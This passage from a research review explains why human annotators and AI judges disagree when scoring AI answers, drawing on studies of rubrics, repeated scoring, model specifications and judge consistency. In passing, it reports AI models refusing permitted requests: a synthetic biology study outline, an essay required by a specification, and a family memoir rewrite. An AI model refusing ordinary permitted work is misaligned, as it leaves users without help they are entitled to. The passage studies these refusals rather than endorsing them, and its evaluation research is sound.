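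To check validity within the same test, the team can add some answers with known faults and compare how far each group marks them down. If scores under the new rubric vary less but annotators also penalize the faults less, the rubric has made the scores more consistent but less useful.

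## Studies that look behind disputed scores

Comparing two rubrics requires new annotators and new scores. Many teams instead have answers that people have already disagreed about, and want to know why. The most direct way to find out is to read these answers and label the likely cause of each disagreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied annotator disagreement in two datasets of paired AI answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose one answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the samples that HelpSteer2's creators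 had left out of the public version because annotators disagreed too much.

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines preferences as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This happened in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

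The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
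| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so the average pair had 1.6 causes. The coders' kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical lists of causes counted as a match. Alpha, with partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62.

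A rubric could settle many disputes about length and format by stating how long an answer should be and when to use lists. At least one of these two causes was involved in between 38% and 58% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, and between 44% and 76% of those in HelpSteer2. The figures are ranges because one pair can have both causes. A rubric could also settle many disputes about technical level by naming the intended reader. Such rules would stop annotators from scoring by their own taste, without changing which answers they like. That helps a team that wants to enforce a standard, but not one that wants to survey opinions.

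Underspecified prompts are harder to deal with. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server as robust and scalable, and the other imitated its command line. An annotator can't work out from a general definition of quality which of these the user wanted. The rubric can only provide a rule for such cases, such as accepting any reasonable reading or rewarding a request for clarification.

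Better rubric wording helps least with errors that some annotators don't notice. Zhang and colleagues' category of errors also includes cases where people disagreed about an error's effect. In those cases, a rubric could set the penalty.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because the coders had to infer why other people disagreed. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. A coder will notice the difference in length, but the annotators may have disagreed about the advice. The researchers also coded only pairs that annotators disagreed on. If 40% of the pairs that annotators agreed on also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little of the disagreement. With only 50 to 100 coded pairs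 per dataset, the margin of error on a figure near 40% is 10 to 14 points.

Xu and colleagues studied why two human rights experts disagreed when marking the relevant facts in 40 court cases. The experts agreed only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.24. The researchers chose measurable stand-ins for the causes they suspected and tested how these related to agreement. They found that the disagreements came mainly from missing information about the legal context.

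### Predicting which answers divide people

Coding by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement automatically. Most reward models give each answer a single number, $r$. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Models that the researchers trained in the standard ways favored one answer nearly as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on merged scores rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

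Their alternative predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each answer, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two rewards then has the distribution

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ allows for people who judge similar answers similarly. During training, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and a difference beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. Suppose A's mean reward is one point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, almost no one should prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 23% of people should. A single-number model would treat these two pairs alike.

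The researchers tested the models using AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement, so guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The model with normal distributions reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the standard models did. A version that predicts the share of annotators who would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

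This method predicts disagreement better than guessing, but not well enough to replace a second panel. Given a divisive pair and an undisputed one, even the best version would rank the undisputed pair as more divisive about 35% of the time. It also can't distinguish a vague rubric from a real difference in taste, because both would produce the same prediction.

Such predictions can still help a team choose which prompts to examine. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a model judge, and read the 50 predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied with a request that others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. In six underspecified cases, one answer was a request for clarification, and it lost five times. A rubric that specified when to refuse and when to request clarification could have changed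 these results, whether or not it matched what most people prefer.

### Asking annotators for their criteria

Annotators can also state their own criteria, so the coder doesn't have to guess them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four AI answers, then rated six prompt-specific criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

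Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one popular criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. For a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, participants thought the answer should make a clear moral objection but also keep a neutral tone and not scold. Two annotators who followed different criteria from either pair would give the same answer very different scores.

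In the six-answer example, this method could quickly show why the panel divided over answers 2 and 3. A and B might rate accuracy at 9 and clarity at 3, while C and D do the reverse. But the ratings record only what people want from an answer, so two people who both rate accuracy at 9 can still disagree about an answer if only one of them notices its mistakes.

People may also come up with their reasons after they have chosen. CoVal's participants ranked the answers before they rated the criteria, so someone who had just put a cautious answer first might have rated caution highly to justify the choice. But asking for criteria first draws attention to qualities that the person might otherwise have ignored. A team could use each order with half of its annotators and see whether the stated criteria differ.

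Hitzig and colleagues checked whether the criteria predicted new choices. They first gave each answer a score. Each criterion the answer met contributed its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore counted as much as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. In a follow-up study using some of the prompts, 982 people ranked the original study's top-ranked answer and two rewritten versions of it. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

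So the stated criteria contain information about preferences, but these scores average over the whole crowd. They don't show whether one person's stated criteria predict that same person's choices, which a team needs to know to explain a disputed score. The researchers also removed unclear or self-contradictory criteria, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". That makes the dataset easier to use, but it discards evidence of confusion that someone testing a rubric would want to keep.

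Criteria can also change as people grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. The study tested a tool that helps people write automatic checks for AI outputs and asks them to grade some outputs along the way. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out their criteria, and some criteria seem to depend on the outputs they have seen.

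An annotator who finds an invented citation in the fortieth answer may check every citation from then on, so the first 39 answers get a more lenient test than the rest. If each annotator sees the answers in a different random order, two people who end up with the same criteria can still disagree about an answer that one scored early and the other scored late. Having annotators score the first ten answers again at the end would reveal the change. Annotators who explain their scores only at the end would probably describe their latest criteria, even for answers they scored using earlier ones.

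### Disputes that discussion settles

If annotators disagree because one of them overlooked something, a short conversation may settle it. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested which disputes discussion can resolve. Their main experiment had 316 crowd workers. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and had a written definition of that relation.

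Workers first labeled the texts alone. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, although some groups lost a member. The groups discussed each text by chat in two rounds. Afterwards, each worker privately chose a label, with "irresolvable" as a third option, and selected the sources of the disagreement from a list. A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label, other than "irresolvable".

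Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if their members attributed it to a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each attribution affected the odds of agreement. For a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of agreeing, the estimated chance drops to 19% if all members blamed a fuzzy definition and to 10% if they all blamed personal taste.

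In this study, disputes about definitions tended to survive discussion because the groups had no rule to appeal to. Workers on the sarcasm task complained that nobody had told them what made a review sarcastic, while one worker on the other task wrote that looking up the definition "made the answer clear". When discussion is used to diagnose a rubric, a dispute that survives may therefore still come from unclear wording in the rubric rather than a real difference in preference.

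However, workers named the source of each disagreement after the discussion, when they knew whether they had agreed. Failing to agree may have led a group to blame the definition. The workers' predictions from before the discussion would have been better evidence, but the regression used their later answers.

On the 25 sentences with a known right answer, workers who discussed their disagreements labeled more accurately than they had alone. They were also more accurate than workers who only reconsidered their labels and workers who saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the arguments, although each of the two comparison groups had only about 25 people.

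Agreement after discussion can also come from pressure to conform. To reduce this pressure, Schaekermann and colleagues used pseudonyms and hid each worker's final label from the rest of the group. Of the groups that started two against one, about half ended with everyone on the majority's side, and the rest stayed divided or moved to the minority's side. The researchers take this as evidence against conformity, but some dissenters who joined the majority may have given in without being persuaded by the arguments. Workers also expected a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave dissenters who were unsure a reason to go along.

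A team should record independent scores before any discussion and keep them. The discussion is most useful for bringing out the reasons behind the scores. If a dissenter changes a score after someone points to a sentence in the answer, the dissenter probably overlooked it. If the group mostly argues about what "clear" means, the rubric needs a definition of the word.

Some disputes need no discussion. Before the groups met, 49% of workers on the sentence task expected missing context to cause disagreement, compared with 4% on the sarcasm task. The workers on the sentence task already had instructions not to guess at missing information, so an on-screen reminder might have been enough. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) likewise matches remedies to causes, recommending more context for ambiguous cases and listing clearer instructions, examples and discussion as ways to reduce other disagreement.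 It notes that collecting the relevant context for every case in advance is often infeasible.

### Scoring the same item twice

Annotators also disagree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The researchers drew the texts from four tasks and chose ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's label 66.7% of the time.

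Self-disagreement gives a baseline for slips and hesitation. Suppose that annotator $j$, each time they see a certain item, chooses label $c$ with probability $p_j(c)$, and that annotator $k$ does so with probability $p_k(c)$. If they don't remember their earlier labels, the chance that $j$ and $k$ disagree with each other exceeds their average chance of disagreeing with themselves by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c\bigl(p_j(c)-p_k(c)\bigr)^2$$

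Subtracting self-disagreement from disagreement with others shows how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The result is zero if both people have the same tendencies, however inconsistent they are.

| Task | Disagreement with others | Disagreement with self | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
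| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

On these figures, inconsistency could account for more than three-quarters of the disagreement between workers. Most of the 33.3% disagreement would remain even if every worker had the same tendencies, but an evaluator who saw only that figure might blame the instructions or look for groups of workers who score differently.

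The largest lasting difference is in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually regard as an objective task. People may have settled but different ideas of how certain a conclusion must be before it "follows", and a rubric could state the required certainty. The difference is smaller for judging offensive language, which is supposedly more subjective. These differences are rough estimates, since there were only 16 workers and 50 items per task.

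Close calls, as well as slips, probably explain some of the self-disagreement. Random slips alone would produce the 25.6% rate on the offensive language task only if workers chose the wrong label about 15% of the time. As with repeated scores, people who repeat a misreading or remember their earlier label look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which inconsistency increased with the time between rounds.

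The researchers suggested that an item is probably subjective if annotators disagree with one another but not with themselves. If annotators also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. To test this, two researchers labeled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels showed no significant relationship to either kind of agreement.

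The test may have failed because the two researchers hardly agreed on the labels it was checked against, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues' coders agreed better with ten causes, perhaps because a reader can see that an answer is long but not whether a dispute comes from taste or ambiguity. The measurements for single items are also noisy. With 16 workers, an item whose true self-agreement is 74% can easily show 60% or 90%. For now, repeated scoring can show how much of a panel's disagreement is stable, but there is little evidence that it can explain the disagreement on a particular item.

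The task format can also change which answers people disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge pairs of AI answers to 720 conversations. Two students judged each pair, both by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, by comparing the two answers directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

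Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a quadratic kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But how much the students disagreed about an item in one format barely predicted how much they disagreed about it in the other (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students differed by at least three points, and only about a quarter of the ambiguous items were ambiguous in both formats. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

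Two scores give a very noisy measure of how disputed an item is, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. Many of the ambiguous items would have changed even if the students had repeated the same format. Still, students do seem to disagree on some items in either format, because the overlap was higher than the 11% or so expected if the two sets were unrelated. A student's choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed on a direct comparison (59%). The study would have needed students to repeat one of the formats to separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

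### How long annotators take

Response times can help distinguish hesitation from a quick slip, and most annotation software can record them at no extra cost. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* reports that annotators took longer over split decisions than unanimous ones. This finding is based on 213 split and 1,887 unanimous decisions, all about students' conversations with a chatbot.

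The raw times needed cleaning before they could be meaningfully compared. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest exceeded 24 hours, presumably because someone had left the page open. Some annotators were more than twice as fast as others. The study capped each annotator's times at that person's 95th percentile, converted them to standard deviations from that person's average, and used the median of the three annotators' values for each decision.

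Even then, the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.32. If times follow a normal distribution in both groups, about 31% of the slowest tenth of decisions would be split, compared with 10% of all decisions. A team that reviewed only the slowest tenth would miss more than two-thirds of the splits. The cleaning steps also don't adjust for conversation length, and long conversations may take longer to read and be harder to judge.

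The time each annotator takes may be more useful than the average. If A quickly gives an answer a 5 and C quickly gives it a 2, they may be applying different criteria without hesitation. If both take much longer than usual, the answer is more likely to be borderline or the rule unclear. A very short time can also mean that the annotator didn't read the answer, as Son and colleagues suspected in their Korean study, so a fast score needs a check before anyone treats it as a firm opinion.

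### More than one acceptable score

An annotator may hesitate because two scores seem equally reasonable, and requiring a single score hides this. If four annotators would all accept both "yes" and "no" when asked whether an explanation is clear, and each picks at random, they will all give the same answer one time in eight. The other seven times, the evaluator will see disagreement even though the annotators hold the same view.

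The model by Guerdan and colleagues separates the effects of interpretation, error and forced selection on a recorded answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators, 60 would accept only "yes" after careful reading, 10 would accept only "no" and 30 would accept both. If a tenth of those who accept a single answer record the opposite one by mistake, six people move from "yes" to "no" and one moves from "no" to "yes", which leaves 55 votes for "yes" and 15 for "no". The 30 who accept both have to pick one, and they choose at random, 15 for each answer. The evaluator therefore records 70 votes for "yes" and 30 for "no". Only nine of the 30 "no" votes come from people who would reject "yes" after careful reading. Six come from mistakes and 15 from people who would have accepted either answer.

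Nobody can work backwards from the 70 and the 30 to the original groups. The revised version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible in general, even when annotators make no slips. Quite different panels can produce the same 60–40 split.

| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Share of the last group who pick "yes" | Recorded votes for "yes" | Would accept "yes" |
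|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | – | 60% | 60% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The exception is a task that tells annotators what to do when several answers seem right. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A rule such as "if in doubt, answer no" would also remove the random choices. Everyone in the last row of the table would then answer "no", and the disagreement would disappear even though nobody's opinion of the explanation had changed.

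On a scale from 1 to 5, forced selection mostly explains small differences. If all annotators consider only 3 and 4 reasonable, their scores will differ by at most one point. For forced selection alone to produce answer 2's scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, each annotator would have to consider every score from 2 to 5 reasonable. It is much more likely that the annotators used different criteria.

The effect can be large when a team uses human answers to choose a model judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They prompted each model for a single answer and for all the answers it judged reasonable. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. A model that resolves these cases differently from people can seem to disagree with them when it would accept the same answers, or seem to agree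 when it would not.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best of the eight models, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when the researchers judged the models by response sets, Claude's decisions about which texts to filter were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The first version of the study compared five models and reported a gap of 34%. Across all tasks, the best way to pick a judge was to compare, for each option, the share of people who included it with the share of the model's answers that included it.

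These figures depend on an assumed chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, because the existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices. The researchers tried different values for this chance, within the range they had measured in the models. When it was below about 20 to 30%, one of the better measures based on forced choices did almost as well as response sets. The 30% gap is therefore a possibility, and a team would need to ask its own annotators for response sets to learn whether it has the problem.

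In the experiments, 100 items with both a single answer and a response set (all the options an annotator finds acceptable) were enough to correct most of the error in the rest. The correction assumes, however, that annotators share habits when they choose between acceptable answers. Response sets also take more thought than single answers, and an annotator who wants to avoid a decision can tick every option.

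A response set doesn't show why a rater found several answers acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues name missing context and an incomplete definition of the quality being rated as two sources of doubt. A rater who ticks both "yes" and "no" for clarity may not know who the explanation was for, or may not know what the rubric means by "clear". The team has to ask which it was before deciding whether to add context to the item or a definition to the rubric.

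## Disagreement between AI models as a test of unclear rules

Human annotation is slow, so some researchers use AI models instead to look for unclear rules. They compare how different models answer the same prompt, or how different model judges score the same answer. If the models disagree, the rules for answering or scoring may be unclear.

### Twelve models and a published specification

Companies that build AI models write documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want the models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in OpenAI's specification by finding prompts on which models disagree.

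The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They paired values at random and had AI models write prompts that forced a choice between the two. In one prompt, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. After removing close duplicates, the researchers had about 300,000 prompts.

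Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the prompts. For each prompt, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), and an automated grader placed the 12 real answers on that scale. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$'s answer for value $v$, the disagreement on a prompt is

$$D=\max_{v}\ \text{SD}_i\left(r_i^{v}\right)$$

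or the larger of the two standard deviations. The researchers flagged prompts with a $D$ of at least 1.5, which is half the maximum. Six answers that score 5 and six that score 2 would just reach it. Unlike the per-item standard deviation, $D$ measures how much different answers to one prompt vary, not how much people disagree about one answer.

Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had trained them all to follow its specification. Three model judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole April 2025 version and decided whether each answer from these models complied. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

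| Prompts (1,000 of each) | All five models pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted prompts into bands by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share of prompts that all five models failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest band to 9.7% in the highest. They take this as a sign of faults in the specification, because at least one of five very different answers should comply if the rules are clear. In some of these cases, they found that helping the user broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

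OpenAI reorganized the specification in October 2026, so these figures describe an older text.

### Other explanations for the failures

Harder prompts could produce the same pattern. Of the prompts that at least one model failed, all five models failed 4.6% in the random set and 6.2% in the set that divided the OpenAI models, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% therefore comes mostly from an increase in failures of every kind. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, also suggests that some prompts tend to produce both inconsistent answers and inconsistent scores. Its five model judges tended to disagree more about prompts on which a model's repeated answers varied more (a correlation of 0.41). To separate hard prompts from contradictory rules, someone who knows the specification could try to write a compliant answer to each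 prompt that all five models failed. If the judges accepted it, the rules allowed a solution that the models had missed.

Differences in training are a likelier explanation for the 77% of disputed prompts with mixed results. The judges passed at least one model on each of these prompts, so they thought it was possible to comply. Two of the five models were also smaller "mini" versions, which may have learned the rules less well. Comparisons across companies are even weaker evidence, because Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't train their models on OpenAI's document. Models from the same company can also differ for reasons unrelated to any rule's wording. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, and Zhang and colleagues trace many such refusals to a separate safety filter that Anthropic added to that model.

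Similar training can also hide a problem from a search for disagreement, because the models may all depart from the specification in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

The judges are another source of doubt. Their Fleiss' kappa over 5,000 answers was only 0.42, and one of them, o3, was also among the models under test. In the band with the most disagreement, the share of prompts that all five models failed was 9.7% when answers were judged by majority vote, but 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

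Claude flagged 48.1% of answers and o3 flagged 35.5%, so part of their disagreement comes from Claude being stricter. But they reached different verdicts on 32.5% of answers, which means that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% and o3 alone flagged about 10%. If Claude were only stricter, it would have flagged that 10% too.

The judges' written reasons are better evidence about the rules than the failure rates are. In one case, a model wrote a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had asked. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less factual. The two sets of labels in *Autorubric* also differed over whether an omission counts as a factual error. In another case, a model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang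 and emojis. Gemini approved the refusal under a rule that lets models push back against requests that harm the user's interests, while Claude objected to it under an exception that lets users have their own material transformed. Zhang and colleagues read such disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. The specification could settle both cases by defining "factual" and stating whether the rule or the exception takes priority.

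### Spread among model judges

When several AI judges score the same answer, the standard deviation of their scores measures their disagreement on that answer, as it does for human annotators. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges from five developers score emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. The standard deviation was low where the average score was near either end of the scale and peaked at 4.23 where the average was about 6.25. The researchers interpreted the peak as a sign of ambiguity in what they were measuring, because the quality of a middling conversation is open to debate.

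But any bounded scale produces such an arch, because it limits the variance more tightly near its ends. At an average of 6.25 on a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4.4, or 5.0 with the divisor $k-1$. A standard deviation of 4.23 is so close to the limit that most of the scores must have been near 1 or near 10. Three 10s and two 1s, for example, average 6.4, even though no judge gave a middling score.

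A fault in the rubric may explain some of these splits. One of the nine qualities was the severity of contradictions in the model's personality, and the instructions didn't make clear whether a 10 meant many contradictions or none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 222 conversations at 8 or more on this quality, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. Huang and colleagues dropped the quality from their main results, but the plot with the peak appears to include it. A sentence explaining the scale would fix this fault, which is unrelated to how hard emotional support is to define.

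The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score everything twice. Its two scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 at every level of quality, with no peak in the middle, so random inconsistency in that judge can't explain the arch. This result doesn't rule out the ceiling as a cause, though, because the ceiling hardly restricts a spread as small as 0.5 except very near the ends of the scale.

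The spread between Claude's two scores was only 0.095 when averaged over all items instead of by level, because Claude gave many items the same score twice. The spread between the five judges averaged 1.44 and was almost unrelated to the spread between Claude's two scores. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between judges, although the other four might be less consistent than Claude.

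The position of the peak also depends on how the researchers sort the conversations. When they sorted by Claude's score instead of the average, the spread was largest for the lowest scores, at 2.32 for scores below 4 compared with 1.15 for scores of 8 or more. If Claude gives a conversation a 2 and the other four judges give it a 9, the average is 7.6. That conversation is grouped with the low scores in one analysis and the high scores in the other, so neither analysis shows which conversations are hard to judge.

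Huang and colleagues also replaced vague criteria with things to count and tested the new criteria on 20 of the most disputed cases. The spread between two strong judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and they agreed exactly on 19 cases. The scores of a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, still varied by about 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that clearer wording can't make up for a judge's lack of ability. The strong judges had already been close to agreement, so much of the original dispute may have come from the weak judge. Some of the improvement could also be regression to the mean, and judges can agree more on a count even when it measures the wrong thing.

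In other comparisons, judges differ mainly in severity. *K-Bench* (2026) had three models judge 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks. The judges ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order, but one scored about a point lower on average than the others. They were within a point of each other 91% of the time on communication but only 60% on scientific accuracy. *K-Bench* explains that a judge of accuracy needs its own view of the science, so gaps in knowledge may matter more here than the wording of the criterion. In *GIM*, agreement was highest on quantitative problems, which had answers a judge could check (kappa 0.87), and lowest on subjective requirements (0.68).

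When two judges disagree, a team can't tell from their scores alone which one is the outlier, so it has to look at the rubric. A third judge can reveal the outlier, although the other two may be wrong. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), which evaluates AI counselors, reports a kappa of only 0.331 between two judges on whether a counselor kept to the goal of the conversation, with one judge consistently harsher. The researchers blamed the boundary between "passive drift" and "maintains implicitly", which no one could check against the text, and rewrote the rubric to require a quotation supporting each decision. The change seems sensible, but low agreement alone would not have shown that the boundary was at fault, because a harsh judge lowers kappa however the rubric is worded.

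*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution on 5,000 real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. If a single dissenter counts as disagreement, five models that each depart from the usual verdict 13% of the time will disagree that often. The researchers also had one model apply the rules under 12 interpretive strategies inspired by law, and changing the strategy could reverse its verdict. Differences in training can't explain these reversals because the model stayed the same, so the different readings must have caused them. The reversals point to an unclear rule only if careful annotators might plausibly read it in those ways.

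### Judges that contradict themselves

Some disagreement between AI judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between repeated scores for the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variance. These repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. The percentage would have been lower if the answers had varied more in quality, and both models are old and weak by current standards.

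Yes/no verdicts on narrow criteria can be much steadier. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge decided three times whether each answer met a criterion. All three verdicts matched in 96% of cases, and only 1.27% of verdicts went against the majority. Most answers met the criteria, which made agreement more likely.

A judge can also contradict itself across task formats. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, describes judges that score one answer higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. It also describes circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People contradict themselves across formats too, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did.

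Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement between annotators is lasting by subtracting the annotators' disagreement with their own earlier scores. This works better for models than for people, because a model in a fresh session doesn't remember its earlier scores.

### One rule in a longer list

An AI judge may read a rule differently depending on the rules around it, and repeating the same request can't reveal this. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect at Princeton with a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's specification. Six models judged 500 conversations, both with each rule alone and with the whole list, and repeated every judgment five times.

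For 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts differed by more than chance would explain. In almost all of these differences, judges reported fewer violations of a rule when they were given the full list than when they were given the rule alone. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and a model said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57. In another case that Liao and colleagues describe, a model told someone who was "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as encouraging illegal behavior when given only that rule, and as "encouraging safe behavior" when given the full list.

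Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the strictest of its separate verdicts. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase may come from the larger number of separate checks, since each can produce a false alarm. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports that a judge wrongly found a violation in 1.27% of separate checks. At that rate, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm for 52% of fully compliant answers, compared with 2.5% for two checks. The number of checks doesn't explain the results for individual rules, though, because each of those comparisons uses verdicts on the same single rule.

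A judge's verdict on a rule in isolation is not necessarily the right one either. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", which a judge can reasonably read differently next to a rule that asks for thoroughness. Lawyers likewise interpret a clause in light of the whole text. Liao and colleagues accept this but object that the judges make these trade-offs without stating them. The judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI gives its highest priority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

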